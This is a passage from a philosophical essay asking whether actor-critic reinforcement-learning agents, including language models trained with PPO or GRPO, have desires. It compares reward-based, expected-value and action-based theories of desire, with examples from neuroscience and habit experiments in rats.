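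The critic also depends on the actor, because the value of a state depends on what the agent tends to do there. If Left gives a reward of 1 and Right gives 0, the true value of the state is the probability of choosing Left. That value rises from 0.50 at the start to 0.67 after two rewards, although the state itself has not changed.

This dependence causes problems in practice because each part learns from the other while both are changing. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the interdependence of policy and value function as the main source of instability when a language model learns from one attempt at each task. Its remedies include training the two at different frequencies and training the critic much more beforehand.

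### Agents that act on their value estimates

In an actor-critic agent, values affect behaviour only by changing the actor. Other designs use values to choose actions directly.

*Q-learning* has no separate actor. The agent learns an action value, Q(s, a), for each action in each state, using the rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest action value available in the next state. A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest value, and occasionally takes another at random to explore. In the Left/Right example, the action value of Left goes through the same numbers as V did (0.5, 0.75 and −0.125). But the action value of Right is still 0, so after the single loss the Q-learning agent switches to Right, while the actor-critic agent still slightly favours Left. The action values both store what the Q-learning agent has learned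 about reward and determine what it does, so without them it would have no basis for choosing.

Planning systems can use both a policy and a value function to choose actions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a policy network trained on moves by human experts. DeepMind improved a copy of this network through self-play, then trained a value network to predict the winner from positions in the copy's games. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead from the current position, using the original policy network to guide which moves it explored. It scored the resulting positions by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, then played the move it had explored most.

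None of these networks learned anything during a match, so the value network influenced AlphaGo's moves without causing any learning. AlphaGo played worse when DeepMind removed the value network's estimates. Deleting the values therefore has the opposite result from deleting the critic in an ordinary actor-critic agent. If someone reversed the reward mid-match by reversing the scores of the simulated games, AlphaGo's evaluations of its moves would change at once, although the value network would keep giving its old estimates. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, also searched ahead during training, so its value estimates affected both its moves and what it learned.

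### Language models with and without a critic

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the actor. The state is the text so far, and each action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one.

The standard actor-critic method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. The critic can be as large as the actor. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, describes an actor and a critic with 122 billion parameters each.

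How much the critic contributes depends on a setting called λ (lambda). Instead of δ alone, PPO multiplies the actor's update by an *advantage*, which adds up the errors from the present step onwards:

A = δ(now) + γλδ(next) + (γλ)²δ(after that) + …

When λ is 0, only the present error counts, as in the fork example. When λ and γ are both 1, the critic's estimates for later states cancel out, leaving the total reward minus V for the present state. At the fork, the two errors of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1, which is the reward minus the fork's value of 0. The critic's estimate for the room has no effect, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

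*T1* sets both λ and γ to 1, so its enormous critic is only a baseline. Qi and colleagues prefer a λ below 1 that depends on the length of the response. With the setting that worked best in their small test, the last error, which contains the reward, has a weight of about 8 per cent in the update for the first token, and the critic's estimates along the way supply most of that update. This also gives the critic's mistakes more influence. With λ at 0.99, training was unstable until Qi and colleagues stopped the critic from predicting rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1.

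#### Replacing the critic with a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four answers is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer's advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's advantage is −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

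The group average serves as a baseline, as the critic does, because it also estimates the reward the current policy will get. But it is recalculated from the rewards each time, and no part of the agent stores it. It also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a good opening step gets as much blame for a wrong answer as the mistake that caused it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that the average reward of eight attempts was a poor estimate of value when applied to every state in an attempt.

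In principle, a critic could reveal the slip, because its value estimate should fall at that point. However, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO critics distinguish between responses but fail to track changes in value within a response. Current critics may therefore provide less step-by-step guidance than the theory suggests.

#### What developers now use

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, open-source developers largely abandoned critics to save memory, keep training simple and avoid unreliable value estimates. Critics have since attracted new interest, partly because repeated attempts at long tasks take a lot of compute.

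Wei and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs. They also measured the updates on a simulated running robot, using about two million attempts to establish the correct direction of policy change. The critic-based updates were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons, but their average direction was always less accurate than GRPO's. Averaging over more attempts reduces noise but does not correct a wrong average, so GRPO should catch up as the number of attempts per update grows.

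The results for language models broadly fit this explanation. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, while GRPO led or tied with 1,024 or more. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. Each terminal setting had only one training run, so small differences there mean little.

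Qi and colleagues used a critic and one answer per question, and matched or beat a group-based method that used the same total number of answers. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) presents a method with neither a critic nor a group, in which the model learns from a single attempt at each task. A critic therefore helps these systems learn, but they can learn without one.

The table compares the designs, including what would happen if someone deleted a trained agent's value estimates and left everything else in place.

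| Design | What chooses the action | What drives learning | Effect of deleting the value estimates after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | The policy | Prediction errors, computed from rewards and the critic's estimates | Behaviour stays the same |
| Q-learning | The action values | Errors in the action values, computed from rewards and later action values | The agent has no basis for choosing |
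| AlphaGo | A search that uses the policy network, the value network and simulated games | Human moves, then the results of self-play | The program plays worse |
| Language model trained with PPO | The model's policy | Rewards, adjusted by the critic's estimates | Behaviour stays the same, and developers usually discard the critic |
| Language model trained with GRPO | The model's policy | Rewards, compared with the group's average | There are no stored estimates to delete |

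## The learning role: reward function, value function or prediction error

If a state is a desire because of its role in learning, the candidates for desire are the reward function, the critic's value function and the prediction error. The policy is not a candidate, because it is what these parts change.

The prediction error is the easiest to exclude. It lasts for one step, while a standing desire can persist for months. Pober reports that this is why Arpaly and Schroeder refuse to identify a desire with a momentary burst of the learning signal. A fully predicted reward also produces no error, yet Nora still wants the tea she has learned to expect at eight every morning. At most, a burst of prediction error could be a brief episode of desire. That leaves the reward function and the critic, and the theories differ on which to choose.

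### Received and expected reward

According to Pober, the brain's reward system continuously computes the reward the organism is receiving now and the reward it can expect in the next moment, and compares the two to produce the learning signal. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with states of the part that computes received reward. On their theory, to desire tea is to be organised so that getting tea registers as a reward. Pober's Revised Reward Theory (2024) instead identifies desires with states of the part that computes expected reward, so to desire tea is to expect, through this system, that tea will be rewarding.

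Pober illustrates the difference with two invented examples. Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and later orders them herself. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one as an adult, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. If an enjoyable food counts as a reward of 1, Marge's system predicted 0 and received 1, while Homer's predicted 1 and received 0.

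Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that Marge desired frog legs before she had tasted them, and that Homer did not desire the Milky Way chocolate bar even though his mouth was watering. Pober thinks both implications are wrong. It is more natural to say that Marge acquired her desire at the dinner party and that Homer very much wanted the chocolate bar.

Pober sometimes infers whether an agent desires something from the sign of the prediction error, which is too hasty. The example works because Homer gets no reward at all. If the bar had given him a reward of 0.6 when he expected 1, the error would have been −0.4, but the bar would still have been a reward and, on the original theory, he would still have desired it.

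Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that people are often wrong about what they desire. Perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Homer may have wanted a certain taste and falsely believed that the bar would still provide it. Pober grants that this is coherent but objects that it gives Marge and Homer different desires from the ones they seem to have. The reply also works only if Marge had liked something similar before. If frog legs tasted like nothing she had ever eaten, her earlier desire could only have been a vague one, such as a desire for food she would enjoy, and that explains very little.

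For Pober, the expectation that matters is the reward system's prediction, not a belief. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish "intellectual" expectations, which are beliefs, from "visceral" ones, which are feelings that reflect what the reward system predicts. Homer's watering mouth is a sign of such a prediction. A smoker could sincerely believe that her next cigarette will be disappointing while her reward system predicts a large reward. On Pober's theory, she would still desire the cigarette.

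Pober's full definition adds an account of the standing state. An animal desires P if its reward system is set to produce a learning signal in response to cues that predict P, where P is directly rewarding. In Homer's case, this addition conflicts with the other half of the definition, which implies that he desires the bar because he expects it to be rewarding. The wrapper is a cue for the bar, but the bar is no longer rewarding, so the addition implies that he doesn't desire it. Pober could repair the definition by requiring only that P was rewarding when the animal learned the cue.

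### The timing argument

Pober's main argument for the theory starts from an experiment with monkeys, which Pober attributes to Schultz and colleagues (1992), rather than from intuitions about Marge and Homer. After a light blinked, a monkey received apple juice if it pressed the left of two levers and nothing if it pressed the right. At first the monkeys pressed both levers erratically, and the learning signal occurred when the juice arrived. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the signal occurred when the light came on and no longer when the juice arrived.

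The paper that Pober cites is about the ventral striatum, a region to which dopamine neurons project. The landmark paper on the dopamine neurons themselves is by Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997). Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons recorded in those experiments fired more in response to an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. These neurons fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived.

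The formula for the prediction error gives the same result, as it did at the fork. If the juice is a reward of 1, then once the monkey has learned, the error is about 1 when the light comes on and 0 when the juice arrives. The monkeys responded to receiving the juice before they had drunk any. According to Pober, this was because they already knew juice, so the sight of it was itself a cue, as a banana's yellow skin is for anyone who has eaten one.

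Pober then argues that a desire's most typical effect is to make us try to get something, and that we have to try before we succeed. The computation of received reward can respond to the juice only once the juice is there, but the computation of expected reward responds to the light, in time to move the monkey to the lever. Pober concludes that the occurrent desire must be activity in the expected-reward part of the system, and that the standing desire must belong to the same part, since an occurrent desire is a standing desire that has become active.

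Arpaly and Schroeder could reject this last step. The monkey's disposition to find juice rewarding trains its predictions, and its predictions then move it to act. On that account, the standing desire causes the occurrent one, and the two need not be states of the same mechanism. Still, Pober's complaint is fair. Arpaly and Schroeder found the reward system by asking what causes the effects of desires, but they didn't ask which of the system's states causes those effects.

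#### Moving the argument to an actor-critic agent

In an actor-critic agent, Arpaly and Schroeder's choice corresponds to the reward function, and Pober's corresponds to the critic. An agent trained on the monkeys' task would learn to press the left lever, and its critic would learn to give the light a high value. That value would rise before the agent acted, as Pober's argument requires.

But the rise in value wouldn't cause the agent to press the lever. The actor chooses from its own stored preferences, and a trained agent keeps choosing the same way after someone deletes its critic. The actor also couldn't learn from V which lever to press, because V gives one number for the situation, whichever lever the agent chooses. So the critic meets Pober's condition that a cause of action must come before the action, but it does nothing to produce the action.

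Pober could answer that the critic helped to form the actor's preferences during training, but so did the reward function, so this can't favour one over the other. If the desire has to be what produces the action at the time, the argument favours the actor instead, which a learning-based theory set aside at the start.

The argument does work for agents that act on their value estimates. In Q-learning, the action values are active at the right time and determine the choice. Whether it works for animals depends on which design their brains resemble. Haas describes two of the brain's decision systems, one for habits and one for planning, and both choose actions by expected value. But Barto's model of the basal ganglia has a separate actor. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 finding that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, rises steadily as rats approach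 a reward they fully expect. Some researchers take these "ramps" to reflect value or motivation, which would support Pober's view. Others show that the standard model, with a small change, can explain them as prediction errors.

#### What the critic's estimate is about

A desire is for something in particular, which makes it hard to identify desire with the critic for another reason. Suppose one room contains tea and another contains coffee, and each drink gives the agent a reward of 1. The critic will assign both rooms the same value. Its estimate doesn't record which drink is in the room, so it can't make one state a desire for tea and the other a desire for coffee.

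Pober requires more than this from an animal. Its brain must represent both the cue and the thing desired, and there must be a real association between the two representations. A basic critic associates the cue only with a number. An agent that also learned a model of which events follow which could meet this requirement, but its desires would depend on the model as well as the critic. The reward function doesn't have this problem, because it is a rule for how much reward each outcome gives.

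### Predictions and direction of fit

Arpaly and Schroeder reject identifying desires with expected reward because the expected-reward system makes predictions, which are true or false, while desires are neither. Schroeder holds that anything that represents the world must be able to misrepresent it. The received-reward system can't misrepresent the amount of reward, because its activity determines how much reward there is. It therefore doesn't represent reward at all, which fits their view of what a desire should be.

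The objection rests on the idea that beliefs and desires differ in *direction of fit*. Someone whose belief doesn't match the world should change the belief, but someone whose desire doesn't match the world has a reason to change the world. Lauria and Deonna list this idea among the dogmas of the subject in their introduction to the collection *The Nature of Desire*. Philosophers don't agree on the labels for the two directions. Lauria and Deonna call the direction of desire "world-to-mind", which is Pober's term for the direction of belief.

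Pober replies with a distinction from the philosopher Bence Nanay. The *intrinsic* direction of fit concerns a representation's content, and the *extrinsic* direction concerns what its owner does with it. Suppose I believe it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, which tomorrow's weather will either match or not. But if I wake to a grey sky, I should give up the belief, whereas the desire would give me a reason to switch on a machine that controlled the weather, if I owned one. The two differ in how I use them, so a desire can have the content of a prediction as long as we don't treat it like a predictive belief.

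This seems a good answer to the claim that desires can't represent. But by Pober's own extrinsic standard, the critic's estimates in an actor-critic agent are beliefs about reward rather than desires. When the agent in the Left/Right example expected a reward of 0.75 and received −1, it lowered its estimate to −0.125, just as a person corrects a belief to fit what has happened. The agent also never uses the estimate to select an action.

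People stop wanting things that disappoint them, as Homer presumably stopped wanting Milky Ways, so being open to correction can't by itself disqualify a state from being a desire. But Homer's expectation also led him to go to the shop, whereas the agent doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose actions. In Q-learning, the agent both corrects its action values by experience and acts on them. Pober's reply therefore succeeds for that design, as the timing argument does, and for the same reason.

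### What addiction shows about the choice

The two theories also disagree about blame. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Arpaly and Schroeder compare a parent who leaves young children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does so to watch a football match. We condemn both, but most of us probably blame the addict slightly less. This is awkward for Arpaly and Schroeder, who judge people by their intrinsic desires, because the addict seems to desire the drug very strongly and care too little about the children.

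Their solution depends on the difference between received and expected reward. Addictive drugs flood the brain with dopamine, and the system that computes expected reward then persistently predicts more reward from the drug than it delivers. Addicts do desire the drug intrinsically, but the false prediction adds motivation out of proportion to that desire. Because the extra motivation doesn't come from an intrinsic desire, it shouldn't count against the addict.

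An ordinary critic would correct a prediction that was too high. If it predicted a reward of 3 from a drug that gave 1, the error would be −2, and with a step size of 0.5 the estimate would fall to 2, then 1.5, and continue towards 1. Dudhabhate and Costa mention the proposal that addiction involves unbounded prediction errors. Suppose the drug acts directly on the learning signal, so that the error never falls below 0.2, however high the prediction. Each dose then raises the estimate by at least 0.1. A critic that started with an accurate prediction of 1 would predict at least 11 after a hundred doses, although the drug still gave 1.

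In this simplified addict, Arpaly and Schroeder would measure the desire by the reward of 1, and Pober by the prediction of 11. On Pober's theory the excess motivation belongs to the desire, so Arpaly and Schroeder's argument for excusing the addict fails, though Pober allows that there may be other excuses. Pober also points out that the evidence comes from Berridge and Robinson, who don't think these brain structures compute expected and received reward, so both sides are reinterpreting it.

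The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* reaches the same conclusion as Pober without relying on his theory. The reviewer argues that a craving is what a strong desire becomes when it isn't satisfied, so a powerful craving is evidence of a powerful desire. Arpaly and Schroeder also argue that addicts act partly from habit. The reviewer replies that tics are purely habitual, yet unlike addictions they are fairly easy to stop once a person notices them, and that cruelty doesn't become more excusable when it becomes a habit.

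The addict's excuse may instead be that the desire is hard to control. According to Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, the desire for an addictive drug takes on a life of its own, but they deny that an addict therefore has no control over what she does. People have little control over their perceptual systems, yet they can still control how perception affects their actions. An excuse based on difficulty is compatible with both theories of desire. The comparison between the two parents is therefore weak evidence for either theory, since a strong desire that is very hard to resist would explain our reaction equally well.

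### Accepting both reward and expected value

Haas avoids the choice with her Valuational Theory of Desire, on which for an organism to desire P is for it to "subpersonally attribute a subjective reward or expected value to P". Haas (2023) explains in *The Evaluative Mind* that "subpersonally" means that a mechanism in the organism makes the attribution, without the person having to judge anything. The reward is subjective because what rewards one person may not reward another. It also depends on the person's goals and situation, so coffee can be valuable in the morning but not late at night. In an actor-critic agent, the reward function and the critic would both make attributions of this kind.

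Haas's theory has the advantage of covering instrumental desires. Schroeder says explicitly that his theory isn't about wanting to take the bus for the sake of the environment. On Haas's theory, taking the bus can have expected value without being a reward, so a person can desire it.

The values in an actor-critic agent fit this idea quite well. V depends on how the agent behaves, so if the agent becomes worse at making tea, the value of standing in front of a kettle falls, while the reward for tea stays the same. Means and ends usually differ in this way. Someone who has forgotten how to ride a bicycle has less use for one, but she may care just as much about where she was going.

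However, defining desire as expected value counts too many things as desired. In the monkeys' task, the light acquires a high value, although it only signals that juice is available and does nothing to produce it. Haas's definition therefore seems to imply that the monkey desires the light. Pober says that cues indicate desires and shouldn't be confused with instrumental desires. A job applicant, for example, may be delighted to see a thick envelope because of what she thinks it means. To distinguish means from signs, an agent needs some information about what causes what, which V doesn't contain.

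The word "or" in the definition creates another problem when reward and value conflict. The simplified addict attributes a reward of 1 and an expected value of 11 to the drug, and the definition doesn't determine how strong the desire is. Haas makes the more radical suggestion that philosophers should perhaps eventually replace the notion of desire with the two technical notions, and use these directly to study weakness of will, self-control and blame in addiction. We could then report both of the addict's numbers without having to decide which one is the desire.

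Naming the two quantities separately is attractive for describing an artificial agent, since both are well defined and nothing is lost. It doesn't settle how much to blame the addict, because someone must still decide which quantity matters morally. And if "desire" covers two different things, then by the standard Arpaly and Schroeder adopted, it is like "jade", which turned out to name two different minerals. They would then lose their reason for thinking that scientists had discovered the nature of desire.

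### Tan's argument that an actor-critic agent has desires

Tan's *Can machines have desires?*, a 2019 senior thesis at Brown University, applies the reward theory to an actor-critic agent that balances a pole on a cart, and concludes that actor-critic agents can plausibly have desires. Tan argues that the number r contributes positively to the learning signal, and that this is what it takes for the agent to constitute something as a reward.

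About a third of the thesis concerns whether the agent represents anything, since the reward theory says that a creature must represent what it desires. Tan relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a system's internal states have content if the system uses their correlations with the world to reliably produce an outcome that some process, such as natural selection or learning, has stabilised. A trained agent keeps the pole up whichever way it tips, whereas a device that always moved the cart to the right would succeed only if the hinge prevented the pole from tipping left. The agent learned its behaviour from feedback, and it uses the prediction error to improve. Following Shea, Tan gives the error two kinds of content. It indicates that reward was higher or lower than expected, and it instructs the agent to adjust its estimate accordingly.

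But the agent that Tan describes is closer to a Q-learning agent that estimates only immediate reward than to a standard actor-critic agent. Its critic keeps two estimates, V₁ for moving forwards and V₂ for moving backwards, and the higher an action's estimate, the more likely the actor is to choose it. The prediction error is δ = r − Vᵢ, where Vᵢ is the estimate for the action taken. In a standard actor-critic agent, the critic has one estimate for each state, the actor doesn't use it to choose actions, and the error includes the value of the next state.

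The central inference still holds after the correction. In a standard agent, r also enters the prediction error with a positive sign, and a higher r makes the agent more likely to repeat its action. If that is enough to constitute something as a reward, then the standard agent also constitutes things as rewards.

Other parts of the argument need changes. Tan says that Vᵢ represents the expected reward because the actor uses it that way when choosing an action. The actor in the standard design doesn't use V this way, so the content of V has to come from its role in computing the error, which is probably enough for Shea. The absence of the next state from Tan's simplified agent matters more. In a standard agent, entering a room of value 0.9 produces a positive learning signal even though the room itself gives no reward. On Tan's account, to constitute something as a reward is for it to have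 a tendency to contribute to a learning signal, so the room would be a reward as well. This problem can't arise in the simplified agent, where only r produces positive signals. To exclude the room, the account needs Schroeder's condition that an intrinsic desire contributes independently of what it is associated with.

The difference also affects how closely the agent resembles a person. In Tan's agent, the estimates learned from reward also guide action, so one set of numbers serves both learning and motivation, whereas the standard agent uses separate ones. Tan can still attribute desires to the standard agent, because the reward theory doesn't require motivation, but can no longer support that conclusion by likening the agent to someone who acts on what she expects to enjoy.

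### Whether the reward function belongs to the agent

Tan says that the critic computes r from feedback, which puts the reward calculation inside the agent. In the usual set-up, the environment supplies the reward. This difference matters under Schroeder's definition, because the creature must use its own capacity to represent P to constitute P as a reward.

Suppose the simulator checks whether the pole is up and gives the agent a point if it is. If the agent's angle sensor breaks and wrongly indicates that the pole has fallen, the agent still receives its points, because the simulator checks the real pole and not the agent's representation of it. The agent's reward doesn't depend on how it represents the pole, whereas Nora's pleasure at the mug of coffee she took for tea depended on how she represented the mug. In Schroeder's sense, then, the agent doesn't constitute the upright pole as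 a reward.

An engineer could change this by computing the reward from the sensor's reading, which would be a version of Barto's "fixed critic". While the sensor worked, the two agents would learn and behave identically, but under the reward theory, only the one with the internal reward function would have a desire. Tan's conclusion therefore holds for some actor-critic agents but not for others that behave the same way.

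Language models raise the same issue. During training, separate software usually scores the model's answers, and developers release the trained model without that software and usually without a critic. If desires are states of the reward function or the critic, a model released without either could have desires only if training had produced something inside it that played the same role. The way developers set up the training doesn't show that this happened.

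Animals present the opposite difficulty, the paradox of reward, because their environment gives them no separate reward signal. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, illustrate this with the video game Ms. Pac-Man. An artificial agent learning the game receives the change in score through a channel reserved for reward, while a human player only sees the screen. One response is to count the animal's body as part of its environment, so that hunger is an external fact that affects the reward for food. But a hamburger is also less rewarding to a vegetarian, or to someone nervous about an exam, and moral convictions and moods are hard to regard as parts of the environment.

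Juechems and Summerfield propose that animals compute reward from *setpoints*, which are internal standards for how things should be. The reward for an outcome is how much closer it brings the animal to these setpoints. Suppose an animal is three units short of water and one unit short of food. Its straight-line distance from the setpoints is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. A unit of water reduces this to 2.24 and a unit of food reduces it to 3, so the reward is about 0.93 for the water and 0.16 for the food. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth.

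A setpoint is a promising candidate for a standing desire because it persists while nothing is happening, lies inside the agent, and determines what counts as a reward. It also explains how a person can still care about having enough to drink when another glass of water would not be rewarding. But it may reverse the order of explanation in the reward theory. Arpaly and Schroeder say that we desire something by constituting it as a reward. If rewards come from setpoints, and setpoints are goals, then things are rewards because we already want them.

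de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, raises a related objection. People presumably acquire new goals by learning. Learning needs something to aim at, and on this view the goals were supposed to provide it. The main alternative, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, identifies reward with inborn signals triggered by things like calories and bodily harm. That gives learning a fixed starting point, but it implies that science and love matter to us only as means to more of these signals. It also implies that the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced them.

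De Font-Reaulx's solution is to separate two jobs that r does in a standard agent, where it both updates the agent's value estimates and is what the agent tries to maximise. In animals, according to de Font-Reaulx, reward signals do only the first job. They are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. Similarly, the signal that light produces in the eye is evidence of how far away an object is, but we see the object's distance, not the signal. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without tasting anything, because she has gained other evidence about its basic value. Someone who produced reward signals artificially would be giving herself misleading evidence, much like an optical illusion.

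If this is right, Arpaly and Schroeder were wrong to think that received reward can't misrepresent anything, since a sweet taste can be misleading evidence of basic value. It would also support Pober's view that the part of the agent that estimates value is a better candidate for desire than the part that delivers reward. But de Font-Reaulx's account doesn't fit neatly with Pober's theory. De Font-Reaulx holds that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivational state aims to track the same quantity. There would then be no intrinsic desires of the kind both reward theories set out to explain.

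The proposal needs something other than the reward signal to determine what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx says that ordinary learning from prediction errors will find the right values if the signal is an unbiased guide to basic value, but will fail if it isn't, for example if basic value is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar. But if an animal has only ever learned from such signals, it is unclear what would make healthy eating, rather than sugar, its target. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world makes the estimates accurate. In the standard actor-critic agent the question doesn't arise, because its designer made r both the signal and the target, and the agent contains no estimate of anything beyond r.

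## The motivating role: whether a policy is a desire or a habit

If a state is a desire because it moves its owner to act, the policy is the obvious candidate in an actor-critic agent, though the learning-based theories leave it out. The policy selects every action, with or without the critic, and it persists while the agent is idle, as a standing desire must. But habits also move people to act, and a policy may be more like a habit than a desire.

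### Three versions of the action-based theory

According to the simple action-based theory, to desire *p* is to be disposed to act so as to bring about *p*. Pober cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get" as the intuition behind the action-based theory. The simple version requires only a disposition because people want many things that they aren't trying to get. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango but has none at home and isn't willing to go shopping. She still has the disposition, because she would take a mango if it were more convenient.

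A policy fits this version well because it covers every state, including those the agent isn't in. A policy for Janet could give a low probability to walking to the shop and a high one to opening the fridge when there is a mango inside. The policy that balances Tan's pole disposes the agent to keep the pole up, so on the simple theory the agent desires an upright pole.

The same policy also disposes the agent to wear out the cart's wheels. If acting "so as to" bring something about only means acting with that result, the agent also desires worn wheels. If it means acting for that purpose, the theory needs an account of purpose, which a list of action probabilities doesn't provide.

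Michael Smith's version solves this problem with the same condition about belief that excludes tics. One desire can then produce different actions as beliefs change. If Janet learns that someone has moved the mangoes to the cellar, she will go there. If an engineer swapped the cart's controls, so that the command for "forwards" moved it backwards, a person who wanted the pole to stay up and knew about the swap would reverse her commands at once. The policy would keep giving the old commands until enough errors had changed it. It contains no belief about what its actions lead to, so on Smith's version the policy alone is not a desire.

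Dennis Stampe's counterexample to the belief version is a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and whose belief makes her serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid the problem by defining a desire as a state that has the *function* of producing action. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but only pumping is its function, since hearts exist because pumping helped earlier animals. The player's belief causes her to double fault, but that isn't the belief's function, so the belief doesn't count as a desire.

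This version gives the policy a better chance of counting as a desire, because learning can create functions much as evolution does. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that if learning preserves a feature of a system because of its effects, producing those effects is the feature's function. Learning preserved the cart agent's preferences because they kept the pole up, not because they wore out the wheels. But learning also preserved them because they led to reward, so it is unclear whether the policy would be a desire for an upright pole or for reward. Also, on the usual form of this theory, as Butlin describes it, part of a desire's function is to motivate action in combination with beliefs, and a policy has no beliefs to combine with.

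All three versions have trouble with desires that no action could serve. For example, a woman may want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two replies: that this is a wish and not a desire, or that she does have some disposition to act, but one a reasonable person is unlikely to follow. In an actor-critic agent, a reward that arrives whatever the agent does raises the critic's value estimate, V, but on average doesn't change the policy. Anyone who thinks the woman has a real desire therefore has a reason to look for it outside the policy.

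### Radioman

The best-known objection to the action-based theory comes from Warren Quinn, who in 1993 imagined a man, called Radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. Radioman doesn't want to hear anything, he gets no pleasure from turning on radios, and his state consists only of this disposition.

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that Radioman's behavior depends on his beliefs, so it is not a reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but will stay out if he believes they are wired with explosives. He therefore meets Smith's condition, yet it sounds wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

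Quinn used the case to argue that such a disposition gives Radioman no *reason* to turn on radios, but he left open whether it was a desire. Smithies and Weiss argue that it isn't a basic desire, meaning one that its owner doesn't have on the basis of any further reason. They hold that a basic desire always gives its owner some reason to act, and that Radioman has no reason to turn on radios. To support the second claim, they imagine him reflecting on what he is doing. He would find nothing to be said for it, and would even have to infer his disposition from watching himself.

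An action theorist should reject the claim that every basic desire provides a reason. People sometimes report pointless urges, such as an urge to step over the cracks in a pavement, and calling these desires isn't obviously a mistake. Smithies and Weiss reply that our ordinary concept of desire includes its role in justifying actions as well as causing them. Typical desires may have both roles, but it doesn't follow that every desire does.

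Smith's own diagnosis is that Radioman wouldn't like the world to be the way he is disposed to make it. People who are disposed to bring something about generally like it when it happens. This could explain why the case seems so strange, even if liking isn't a necessary part of desire.

The Radioman case also supports the reward theory less than it may appear to. Pober points out that Arpaly and Schroeder don't have to attribute a desire to Radioman, since they deny that a disposition to act is enough for one. But Pober also considers a modified Radioman who is the same except that his reward system produces the right kind of signal when he turns on a radio. The reward theory implies that this man desires to turn on radios, yet adding an unconscious learning signal hardly makes it more natural to say that he does.

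Like Radioman, an actor-critic agent is disposed to act without any evident liking for the results. But it is less flexible than he is, since Radioman would use an unfamiliar switch if he learned what it did, while the policy that controls the cart couldn't use that information. Anyone who counts the policy as a desire would have to accept that a desire can have even fewer of the usual features than Radioman's state has.

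### Habits and the devaluation test

Suppose Nora goes off tea altogether. The next morning, thinking about work, she turns into the street with the tea shop and only notices halfway along. Something moved her to go that way, but it would be odd to say that she still wanted tea or wanted to be in that street.

Critics of the action-based theory have long argued that desire is only one of the states that can start an action. Their usual example is a judgement that something is good or obligatory, which may lead a parent to attend a school meeting she would prefer to miss. Habit is a simpler example, and the function version of the theory doesn't exclude it, because if Nora's habit has a function, it is to make her turn into that street.

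Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to distinguish habits from *goal-directed* actions. A goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action produces and on the outcome's current value. A habit is a direct link between a situation and a response. If the outcome loses its value, a goal-directed action should therefore stop at once, while a habit should continue until the animal experiences the action's outcome again.

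Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the classic experiment in 1981. They first trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after the rats had eaten the pellets. Over several pairings, these rats ate fewer and fewer pellets. Rats in a comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times, so they had no reason to connect the two.

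Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered pellets. Withholding the pellets was essential, because otherwise the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, they could only combine their earlier knowledge that pressing produced pellets and that pellets had made them ill. The rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed less than the others, which is evidence that their pressing was goal-directed.

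Other experiments have produced the opposite result. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned to press one lever in response to one signal and another lever in response to a different signal. Lithium chloride again reduced how many pellets they ate. But when the levers delivered nothing, these rats pressed as much as rats that had received a harmless injection, and they still chose the correct lever for each signal. The rats with the aversion pressed less only after pressing had started to deliver pellets again.

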